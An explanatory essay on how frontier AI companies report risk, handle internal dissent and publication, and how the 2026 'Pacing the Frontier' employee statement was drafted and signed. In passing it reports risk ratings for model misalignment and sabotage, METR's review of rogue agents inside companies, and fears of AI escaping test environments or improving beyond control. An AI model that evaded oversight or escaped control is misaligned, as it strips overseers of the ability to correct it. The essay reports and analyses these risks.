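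It also argued that faster researchers don't produce equally fast progress, because they still need computing power to test their ideas. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview multiplied their output by about four. Anthropic calculated that this raised the pace of progress by less than a factor of two, and that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times as much uplift. A simple model shows what that implies. If progress grows as output raised to some power e, then

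40^e = 2, so e ≈ 0.19, and 4^0.19 ≈ 1.3

On these assumptions, quadrupling researchers' output speeds up progress by only about 30%. If e were 0.5, the same gain would double the pace of progress and the model would cross the threshold. The finding therefore depends at least as much on the estimate of e as on anything the staff said about the model.

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Anthropic used a poll of 130 research staff to show how much AI was accelerating its work. The median answer was again about four times as much output, which the company thought somewhat too high. The two documents are compatible, since one is about output and the other about progress. But Anthropic was able to survey 130 people about productivity in the same spring that it asked 18 whether the model could do a researcher's job.

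In the first weeks of internal use, some employees credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions of its own. Anthropic looked into each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an idea that a person had given it. The company acknowledged that it had checked only the positive claims, which creates some bias. It had followed up the Opus 4.6 survey in the same one-sided way. A company that investigates reports of surprising success should also investigate a few reports of ordinary failure, in case someone has overlooked what the model did well.

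Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, but held this view "with less confidence than for any prior model".

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's next Risk Report, published on 14 August and covering events up to 15 July, raised the risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). The company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic still judged its models to fall short of the doubling threshold, but was less confident of this than before.

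*Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) also describes a better test that the company had found, CoBench, in which a model has to find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably. Model 2, an unreleased model for internal use, scored 62.8%, and the company thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. This is easier to check over time than a box marked "<50%", because readers can see how far each new model is from 85%. That threshold is still a matter of judgement, and small differences in score may mean little. Mythos 5, for example, scored 50.3%, less than the older Mythos Preview's 54.8%.

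The words "low" and "very low" are harder to interpret. thezvi doubts that Anthropic has a strict definition of either, whereas the climate panel ties its terms to probabilities. The labels are also easy to confuse. In June Anthropic corrected a system card's summary, which had described alignment risk as "low" when the main text said "very low". Outsiders could not have worked out from the evidence which label was right.

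Anthropic revises its labels when it learns more. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out that the August report downgraded a verdict the company had given itself in February. This is a good reason to publish such reports regularly, and a reason not to treat any single rating as final.

In both February and August, Anthropic wrote that it did "not have consensus on a specific likelihood" of serious harm once AI can automate most research. Companies rarely admit this in official documents, but Anthropic did not publish the range of its staff's opinions, which would have been much more informative.

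### Who advises and who decides

Many people at Anthropic can comment on a risk report, but few can change the decision. The Stress-Testing Team and other technical employees can read the passages removed from the public version, and Anthropic asks its reviewers whether removing them was appropriate. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors, has been able to request an external review, and it must approve the reviewers. According to thezvi, it did not request one for the August report. A review would have been useful because the company was less confident than before and nobody outside it could try the model the report covered.

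Anthropic also reviews models before using them widely inside the company. For Model 2, this review was much shorter than the one before a public release and consisted mostly of discussions among the main people involved. Staff also had to rely largely on evidence from earlier versions of the model. A quick review is understandable at this stage, but it means a few colleagues make the first important decision before most of the evidence exists.

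OpenAI and Google DeepMind assigned the same work differently in the frameworks they published in 2025. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of employees reviewed the evidence and made recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decided, and the board could reverse the decision. At Google DeepMind, internal councils reviewed and approved the company's response when a model approached a dangerous level of ability. Both arrangements give safety staff a formal role but, unlike Anthropic's pilot, neither gives the public a dissenting opinion to read.

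### What four companies let METR publish

An outside organisation can also write the report itself, as METR did with its Frontier Risk Report on rogue AI agents inside four companies. The companies gave METR access to their internal models and the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR first wrote a private report for each company. After each company approved the unpublished facts that METR could use, METR wrote the public report.

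The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication. In response to their comments, METR made small changes for accuracy and added some information. The companies had no veto, so METR had more independence than in the Opus 4.6 review. It could also compare what several companies told it, so it depended less on any one of them.

The companies still influenced what readers learned. They could remove or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only when it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details disappeared without a note. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question. It explained that its work depends on good relationships with the companies.

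METR disclosed all this itself, which makes its conclusions more credible. But the absence of a criticism doesn't mean that METR found nothing to criticise, and readers can't use the report to decide which of the four companies is the most careful.

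## Why does disagreement inside AI companies complicate what they say in public?

A frontier AI company can agree on an official position, as Anthropic did when it rated the risks of its own models, even if its employees still disagree. Outsiders learn what employees believe from resignation posts, personal essays and journalists' sources, but they usually don't find out how many colleagues share those beliefs. A company can reduce the confusion by controlling what its staff publish, but then outsiders have to wonder what it held back.

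### Who decides what researchers may publish

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing economic research with unwelcome findings, such as how many jobs AI might replace. At least two members of the economic research team had left, including the economist Tom Cunningham. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), Cunningham's farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm."

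OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson said the company had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and that the work covered disruptions as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote internally that OpenAI should discuss hard subjects, but that a company that puts AI into the world must also "take agency for the outcomes".

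Neither reply settles whether OpenAI withheld unfavorable research. A team can produce more studies than before and still withhold the unfavorable ones. Kwon's message could mean that OpenAI should help displaced workers as well as count them, or that it should withhold a bad result until it has a remedy to offer. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds to the doubt by pointing out that Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the global affairs chief and a well-known expert in damage control. But some of WIRED's sources were anonymous, and neither eWeek nor Gizmodo identifies a finished study that OpenAI withheld.

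Selective publication can mislead even when every published sentence is true. Suppose economists at Larkfield, the invented company, finish 20 sound studies, 10 with good news about AI and jobs and 10 with bad news. Larkfield publishes nine of the good-news studies and three of the bad-news ones. Readers see 12 studies, 75% of them favourable, and can't correct for the selection because they don't know about the other eight. If Larkfield announced each study before it knew the result, readers could make that correction.

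The subject matters commercially. Amodei had warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) reports that by May 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was "delighted to be wrong" about such losses, which had been smaller than he expected. Altman may well have been right so far. But after the dispute over OpenAI's economists, the lack of gloomy research from the company was poor evidence that he was.

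Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had complained before Cunningham did. When he left in October 2024, he said that so many people reviewed the company's publications that it had become hard to publish on every topic that mattered. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he also gave other reasons for leaving, including a wish to work on problems that affect the whole industry, and still called OpenAI an exciting place for many kinds of work.

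Google had a similar dispute in 2020. Managers asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google employees' names. Gebru objected and set conditions for staying. Google treated this as a resignation, but Gebru said she was fired. Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, said the paper ignored relevant research and had reached reviewers too late. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to delay some "strategic" papers by six months. One employee said it had blocked a paper that made its Gemini model look worse than a rival, and another on flaws in ChatGPT because publishing it might seem hostile. DeepMind replied that its teams could still publish.

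Companies have good reasons to review papers, such as protecting trade secrets or catching errors. But when a paper fails review, outsiders can't tell whether the company objected to its quality or its conclusion.

### When staff contradict the company

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, two months before any Anthropic shares would have vested, and told a reporter, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Giving up the shares gave the resignation much of its force because it makes the warning hard to dismiss as marketing, although Coxon still held equity in OpenAI, a previous employer. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) also reports that Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast competitors. The word "whistleblower" is therefore a little misleading, since Coxon revealed no broken rule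 but objected to the race itself and feared that it would force companies to cut corners later.

Coxon claimed in a thread that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully in the press to sound reasonable but voice their fears in private. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces the thread in Turkish.

Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic supported parts of the departing researcher's warning. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and personally estimated the chance at more than 10%. Hubinger thought Anthropic was doing its best but said it did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks was posting in a personal capacity, according to Nolan (2026) in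 *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

It was unclear whom Hubinger and Marks were speaking for. Hubinger's "we" could mean the alignment team, Anthropic or the whole field. Marks disclaimed speaking for Anthropic and then described what AI developers in general believe.

Readers could also have seen a contradiction where there was none. Hubinger had co-written the internal review that endorsed Anthropic's "very low" rating for sabotage risk in 2025. That rating covered the models Anthropic had at the time, whereas the 10% figure covered everything anyone might build in a decade. But somebody who hears "very low" from the company and "greater than 10 percent" from its head of alignment science will probably conclude that one of them is lying.

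Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment, according to Huamani's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). It had recently said that it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. That same month, according to Business Standard's *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*, Amodei called for a global slowdown in an essay, and Altman agreed that AI development should slow. The official line had moved towards the dissenters' position, though the break-in at Hugging Face probably influenced that shift at least as much as Coxon did.

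At OpenAI, the contradictions involved the company's leaders. On 6 September the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for voluntary slowdowns in the essay quoted earlier. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) notes that on the same day the company reported that its AI agents did 3.1 days of work for every human workday. Two days later OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

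Pachocki had written "I believe", but the essay appeared on OpenAI's website, and Altman publicly called it an important contribution. Libero's *L'IA sta andando troppo veloce* reasonably concludes that this made it more than one executive's opinion. Later that week, Altman told staff that OpenAI might slow down, perhaps together with other companies. People who knew of the meeting described it to Bloomberg, whose report appeared in The Business Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). OpenAI declined to comment, which left the public without a stated company policy.

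Pachocki's essay also asked for mandatory safety thresholds that outside auditors could verify. Axios reported that Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. The two positions could be consistent if OpenAI wanted national or international audits instead of a different law in every state. If so, it would have been better to say so on the day it published the essay.

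### When private views look like company policy

Employees' internal discussions sometimes become public without their intending it. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should give superintelligent AI some power to make decisions. The article appeared on 25 November 2026, a week after the company's stock market listing. People familiar with internal discussions described a consensus among "some employees" that people will cede authority to such systems safely, and often should.

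A consensus among some employees could involve ten people or a thousand, since any group of people who all agree has a consensus. The description also combines a forecast ("will") with a recommendation ("should"). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that the view was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, but added, "People don't always think it's good. Some people do." An engineer who expects a handover and dreads it would agree only with the forecast.

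The headlines made a stronger claim than the text. Mills's opening sentence was about "some decision-making power", but the page title was about an "Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency", and the headline was about "surrendering human free will", a position that no Anthropic employee takes in the article.

Mills had evidence about Amodei as well as unnamed staff. In February, Amodei had said of life-critical decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and in 2024 he had predicted that AI systems would lead research and order humans around. Mills also included Amodei's remark that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions, and a spokesperson's statement that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

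Amodei replied the same day in a post on X, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints in full. He called it "absurd" to attribute such a belief to someone who had written hundreds of pages in favour of democratic control of AI. He argued that the article had confused AI governing society, which would be "a terrible idea", with AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. His view on automating tasks was mixed. For example, he did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision.

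This distinction removes much of the apparent conflict, because someone can trust an AI system to drive a car without wanting it to write traffic law. It works less well for decisions in between, such as who gets a donated kidney, which is a task for a hospital but also an exercise of power over patients. Amodei acknowledged countless hard cases. The news agency AFP complained in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, published in The Straits Times, that the post did not address Amodei's earlier remarks. That is only partly fair, because Amodei did defend a remark that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary to defend democracy, but did not address those about life-critical decisions and research.

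The larger gap in Amodei's answer is that he could only deny holding the view himself. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Axios stood by its story. Both sides could be right if Amodei rejects a handover that some employees expect or favour. Anthropic had polled 130 research staff about their productivity that spring, and it could have run a similar anonymous poll that asked employees separately what they think will happen and what they think should happen. The results would have been far more informative than the article or the denial.

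Rival executives joined the public dispute. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, had written that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman had defended human agency. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans while selling much the same products. Castro observes that Altman's comments resemble Amodei's stated position, so the dispute was largely among people who all said that humans should govern.

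### What the law lets people say

Several kinds of law affect what a company or its staff can say about AI. Competition law, which limits what rival companies can agree to, is a separate matter.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What it restricts or protects |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | Current and former employees | Forbids them to reveal trade secrets and other non-public facts, but not to state opinions |
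| Non-disparagement agreement | Mostly former employees | Forbids them to criticise the company, even on the basis of public facts |
| California's SB 53, on whistleblowers | Employees who assess or manage the most serious safety risks | Protects certain reports to managers and authorities |
| California's SB 53, on companies' statements | Frontier developers | Forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
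| US securities law | The company and those who speak for it | Limits promotion before a share sale and forbids misleading investors |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | The company | Forbids unfair practices and deceptive claims to consumers |

Non-disparagement agreements do the most to limit what the public learns about disagreement inside AI companies. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees had to sign a lifelong agreement or risk losing equity they had already earned, and that they could not reveal that the agreement existed. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a former employee who voiced no criticism was satisfied or had been silenced. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, and the company released most former staff from the agreements.

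The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to encourage open criticism as long as it doesn't reveal trade secrets. They also asked companies not to punish staff who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. They argued that existing protections were not enough because these mostly cover reports of illegal acts, and much of what worried them was legal.

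SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects covered employees who report concerns to a manager, the state attorney general or a federal authority. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the act does not protect a post on X or a conversation with a journalist, so an employee who goes public has to rely on other laws or on the employer's tolerance.

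This protection is narrow. Larkfield's engineer knows that six of the 40 test tasks had published solutions, but an inflated test score isn't a danger to public health, so the engineer probably couldn't claim protection for reporting it. If Larkfield used the score to mislead the public about a catastrophic risk, that could violate the act, and an engineer whose job included managing such risks could report it to the attorney general. Telling a newspaper might still breach the confidentiality agreement. Posting "I think our tests are too easy" would reveal much less and carry less legal risk, but readers couldn't check it.

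Securities law can both discourage and require disclosure when a company prepares to list its shares. In the months before a listing, regulators can treat publicity that stirs up interest in the shares as an illegal offer, so lawyers have a reason to keep executives quiet. Yet the prospectus must disclose important risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Coxon resigned during this period, after Anthropic had filed confidentially in June. The law can't explain all of Anthropic's reticence, since Amodei published a long essay about the dangers of AI that same month.

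Internal dissent doesn't automatically make a company's stated opinion misleading. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the US Supreme Court considered a business that tells investors it believes its conduct is lawful, without mentioning that one junior lawyer had doubts while six senior colleagues approved. The court said the omission would not mislead investors, even if the junior lawyer later proved right, but that a company could mislead them by giving the same opinion without consulting any lawyer. If Marks is right that concern at AI companies rises with seniority, a company that told investors it considered the danger remote couldn't easily compare its dissenters to that junior lawyer.

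In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. These inquiries let officials compare a company's assurances with its internal documents. That should discourage false assurances, but it may also discourage employees from putting their doubts in writing, which would be bad for safety.

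### Should safety researchers take public positions?

Researchers disagree about whether they should speak publicly, even where the law allows it. In 2025, safety researchers inside and outside the companies argued about whether employees should speak publicly if they think the race to superintelligence should stop but still work at a company taking part in it.

Those who wanted concerned employees to speak publicly said that policymakers look to the companies' own staff for signs of whether the danger is real. They argued that saying AI is risky is very different from saying "please stop everyone, including us", and that elected officials had noticed the companies only ever said the first. In their view, a researcher who thinks the whole race is reckless but gives a cheerful interview about technical progress without saying so leaves listeners with a false picture, which a passing sentence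 would be enough to correct. They thought that even a dozen respected people at one company could make it easier for colleagues, and eventually leaders, to express the same view.

A safety researcher who opposed this thought that a ban was politically unrealistic and that more modest policies were likelier to do some good. Many safety staff do not want a ban, so the public would hear conflicting messages whatever the others said, and a few little-known employees would add nothing to the warnings of someone as famous as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Senior managers might also come to see safety researchers as troublemakers and stop listening to their proposals for changing how the company trains its models. An internal memo would be less risky and might persuade more people.

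Companies tend to permit interviews on the understanding that staff will avoid quotes that could become damaging headlines, and communications departments often require the right to edit podcasts. One researcher admitted that listeners may draw wrong conclusions as a result, but thought this was worth accepting. Those who disagreed thought that a company that withdrew permission over one honest sentence would be using its safety researchers for appearances.

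A former OpenAI employee remembered being afraid to speak publicly even when they were roughly indifferent about leaving, and later could not name many concrete things they had to fear. An Anthropic employee who favoured a moratorium, by contrast, said that expressing such views inside the company had few negative consequences, but did not assume that this was true elsewhere.

The events of 2026 partly support both sides. The researcher who opposed speaking out had doubted that even 50 employees would publicly ask for everyone to stop. More than 1,200 signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement in July, but they asked for the ability to slow down, which is a much easier request to sign. Coxon had far more effect than one little-known employee was expected to have, but Axios' *The AI twilight zone* points out that Amodei and others had issued similar warnings for years, and attributes the difference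 to tone and timing. Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon and stayed at Anthropic, but outsiders would never see whether this reduced Hubinger's influence.

On balance, researchers should take some care not to give listeners false impressions, though they don't owe the public a position on every policy, particularly if they are unsure. An expert who can't discuss whether the AI race should continue can say so in one sentence.

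### One company voice or open disagreement

A single official position is easier to understand, and outsiders can hold the company to it. When employees disagree publicly, outsiders see a biased sample of their views, because the employees who post are likely to be the most alarmed or the most enthusiastic, and the most dramatic posts spread the most.

A company's public statements are more credible when its employees are free to contradict them. If Larkfield calls its model safe and a thousand employees could object without penalty, their silence is some evidence that the claim is true, but it is almost no evidence if they have all signed non-disparagement agreements. Allowing employees to disagree openly therefore also helps the company when they agree with it.

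Researchers need somewhere to share half-formed ideas, and they will share fewer if they expect to read them in the news. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, October 2026) used internal Slack messages to describe the politics at OpenAI. Such leaks may inform the public, but they also give managers a reason to restrict internal discussion. Letting staff publish disagreements under their own names removes at least one motive for leaking.

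Openness seems to hurt business less than executives might fear, at least for Anthropic. CBS News' *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends so much time warning* observed in late 2025 that disclosing alarming test results did not seem to have hurt the company's business. In September 2026 David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, demanded a halt to Anthropic's stock market listing until Coxon's claims were investigated, according to The Daily Wire. Anthropic went public two months later in what AFP called a record-setting debut. Mills (2026), *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reported that its shares fell below their first-day price on the day of the Axios dispute, but the debut had already been rocky. Anthropic also markets itself as the careful company, so frank employees suit its image better than they would suit a rival's.

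The political damage may be greater. Mills found that some AI leaders were privately frustrated by talk of handing decisions to AI because they feared it would add to the public backlash. An official line can't prevent that backlash if journalists can find employees who disagree with it. A company would do better to keep one official position, let staff dissent in a personal capacity, and publish anonymous polls on the questions that divide them. Then a reader who came across an alarming post could check whether 5% or half of the author's colleagues shared its view.

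## How are joint statements by AI researchers written and signed?

An employee who wants to warn the public can post alone, as Coxon did, or sign a statement with hundreds of colleagues. A joint statement shows how many people agree, but someone has to find wording they all accept, and most of them must decide whether to sign before they know who else will. The best-documented recent case is *Pacing the Frontier*, which employees of frontier AI companies published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Coxon signed it, and quit Anthropic six weeks after it was published.

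### Three paragraphs and a thousand names

The signers begin by saying that they hope AI will create a dramatically better future, but that this is not guaranteed. They write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk AI will then improve faster than people can understand or control it. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. The signers' one request is that the US government support an international effort to build those tools.

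Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the language, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports. The statement was therefore not a staff revolt, at least at OpenAI and Anthropic, which both endorsed it within a day in slightly different terms. Anthropic said that it supported the petition, while OpenAI wrote that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

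Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (Huxiu, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an objection on the same day, arguing that preaching AI doom and centralising control was the greater danger. But it also reports that Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed. The first 20 names on the site include Amodei, but not Altman, Hassabis or Zuckerberg.

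A copy of the launch-day list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, contains 1,134 signers, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. According to Huxiu, the organisers verified the signers' identities, so readers can trust that the anonymous signers are real, but can't tell whether they train models or recruit staff. The organisers also cared about presentation. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" signed with a real name and said that the organisers found the pseudonym "cooler".

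Willison (2026) noted in *Open letters about AI development* that 1,324 people had signed by 2 August, including Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company. About 86% of those names had been listed on the first day.

### What share of the staff signed?

These companies employ many thousands of people, so a thousand signatures represents a minority of their staff. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reproduced estimates by the AI researcher Andrew Trask in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

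| Employer | Signers | Employees according to LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The signer counts are good enough. Trask got them by searching the site for each company's name, which could also pick up mentions in the comments, but akrolsmir's slightly lower counts give almost the same percentages.

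The denominators are much less reliable. LinkedIn users enter their own employer, and some forget to change it when they leave. Google employs far more than 10,219 people, so that figure presumably covers little more than DeepMind, yet the signers include a security chief at Google Cloud. The totals also include sales and office staff. If half of Anthropic's 5,567 people did technical work and nearly all its signers came from that half, almost a fifth of its technical staff signed. Mowshowitz points out that the best-known researchers signed at a far higher rate than the overall 4%.

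A missing signature is also hard to interpret. Some employees disagreed with the statement, but others may have missed it, disliked petitions or worried about their manager's reaction. A much larger share will sign when they have more at stake. After the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, about 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned. That letter concerned their own jobs and shares, and it was aimed at a board of a few people. So the signing rates of 3.3% at OpenAI and 9.8% at Anthropic don't show that the other 96.7% of OpenAI's staff opposed the 2026 statement, or that Anthropic's staff are three times as worried.

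### Words that people with opposite views can sign

Mowshowitz thinks the drafters won so many signatures mainly by separating preparation for a slowdown from the slowdown itself. An engineer who thinks it is too early to slow down may still want to be able to do so later. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signers and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". The drafters also chose the word "pace", which had fewer past associations than "pause" or "shutdown", and did not specify the danger. "Emerging risks" can mean cyberattacks or human extinction, so someone worried about hackers can sign without agreeing that extinction is a prospect.

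Some readers immediately missed the distinction between asking for a way to slow AI development and asking for a slowdown. Gold reported for CNN that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, explained that the staff had not yet asked anyone to slow down. Drafters can't control the headlines, but they should expect many people to misread such a request in the same way.

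At launch, 70 signers had left public comments, and these reveal how much disagreement the wording covered.

| Question | One signer's view | Another signer's view |
|---|---|---|
| Is the current pace dangerous? | Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic thinks it isn't yet | David Clyde of OpenAI is afraid of every path without a negotiated slowdown soon |
| Would slowing down help? | Danny Sawyer of Google thinks it could do more harm than good if done carelessly | Luke Bennett of Anthropic sees nothing to lose from slowing down together |
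| Who should act? | John Schulman of Thinking Machines wants companies to start voluntarily | Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wants binding regulation now |
| What about other countries? | Dylan Moore of OpenAI wants the United States to keep its edge | Michael Thiessen of Google wants to work with China |
| How will AI turn out? | Nate Kratzer of Meta thinks good outcomes are most likely | Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic calls the attempt to build it "insane and suicidal" |

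Joshua Achiam of OpenAI was not sure that automated AI research was the right thing to pace. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want an indefinite ban on AI development. Joseph Krisciunas, another OpenAI employee, gave "a bit of a conflicted endorsement", citing firm opposition to regulatory capture, in which companies bend rules to their own advantage.

The 1,134 signers agree that it would be better to have the option of slowing down AI development. But the count measures only that agreement, and about 6% of the signers chose to write comments. Readers would have learned much more if the form had also included two anonymous multiple-choice questions, such as whether AI development should slow down now and how likely the signer thinks a catastrophe is.

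### Was the statement too soft?

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks that superhuman AI would probably destroy humanity, went through the statement clause by clause and objected most to the opening. He said that experts disagree about whether the chance that AI destroys civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that engineers who disagreed that much about a bridge's safety would close it rather than begin by saying that better commutes are "not guaranteed".

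Soares suspected that ordinary readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of test environments, while many signers meant machines that replace humanity. He thought the phrases about security measures and oversight would then reassure readers that familiar methods could handle the problem, which he thinks is false once AI systems start to improve themselves rapidly. He wanted the signers to ask for an option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". He was still glad the statement existed and praised its clear warning about automated research.

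Mowshowitz agreed that the opening sentence was too soft, and would have preferred "potential upside" to "potential". But he defended the ambiguity as deliberate and correct, arguing that many people would not have signed a statement with the word "stop" in it. The signers also describe their request as building on existing work to monitor new models. Soares had dismissed this phrase as the companies covering themselves, but Mowshowitz read it as a pitch to the White House, which had started that work. He thought the drafters had said about as much as they could without losing important signers.

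Nobody can check that last judgement, because nobody tried a harsher version on the same people. It seems plausible, given signers like Sawyer and Hadfield. But Soares has the better argument about readers. A politician who has never heard of the dispute would learn from the statement that AI insiders want preparations, but not that some of them fear for everyone's life. The personal comments express that fear, but few politicians will scroll down to read them.

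### Why people wait for others to sign

The first person to sign a petition may annoy a manager or look eccentric, but the five-hundredth risks very little. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled such situations in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will.

Suppose ten employees at Larkfield, the invented company, all want to sign a petition, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The employee with threshold 0 signs unprompted. The employee with threshold 1 sees that signature and signs too. There are now two signatures, which is enough for the employee with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have signed.

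If the second employee's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the first employee still signs, but everyone else is waiting for at least two signatures, so the petition ends with one. A journalist would see a united workforce in the first case and one eccentric in the second, though nine of the ten employees have the same thresholds in both.

The general rule is simple. Let F(n) be the number of employees whose threshold is n or lower. If people sign one after another in public, the count stops at the smallest n for which

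F(n) = n

In the original group, that number is 10. In the altered group, F(1) = 1, so the count stops at 1. But F(10) = 10 there too, so ten signatures would also be stable if the group could reach ten.

Private pledges can get everyone in the altered group to sign. An organiser asks each employee in confidence how many others would have to sign, then publishes the longest list on which everyone's condition is met. Here that list has all ten names, because each employee would appear beside nine others and nobody asked for more than nine. The two employees with threshold 2 could also solve the problem by agreeing to sign together. Each would then see two other names, and the remaining employees would sign in turn.

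The *Pacing the Frontier* organisers almost certainly collected most of their signatures before launch, since more than 1,000 names appeared within hours and the list grew by only 17% over the next five days. It isn't public whether any signers made their pledge conditional on others signing. Signers have to trust the organiser with this method, because an organiser who leaks the list of a failed petition exposes the people who wanted the protection of a group.

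Waiting for others to sign also makes a statement less informative to readers, since an engineer who signs because Pachocki did is hardly giving an independent opinion. Organisers can reduce this problem, as in a Delphi study, by asking people to commit before showing them who else has.

### From private worry to common knowledge

A published list also makes worry about the pace of AI common knowledge in Aumann's sense, which means that everyone knows about the worry, knows that everyone else knows, and so on. Before July, many employees may have been worried and even guessed that their colleagues were too, but each could still doubt that the others would say so. Schulman gave creating this common knowledge as a reason for signing. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in the United States, in China and at different companies see that the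 others also want to slow down.

The statement achieved only part of what Klingner described. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta employed 1,116 of the 1,134 people who signed on launch day, so the list showed almost nothing about China. The statement also showed that the signers wanted the option to slow down, but not that they wanted to use it.

Common knowledge may not be enough to make companies slow down. Axios calls their position a classic prisoner's dilemma. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company gains by racing ahead even if it is certain that the others will slow down, so a slowdown would require inspections and penalties, and knowing what rivals want wouldn't help. If each company would prefer to slow down once the others did, its position would be more like that of the ten employees, and a visible agreement might be almost enough. The signers asked for technical tools as well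 as goodwill, which is sensible because nobody knows which situation the companies are in.

### Long arguments and short sentences

Other groups have made different choices about what to ask, how much to explain and whom to invite.

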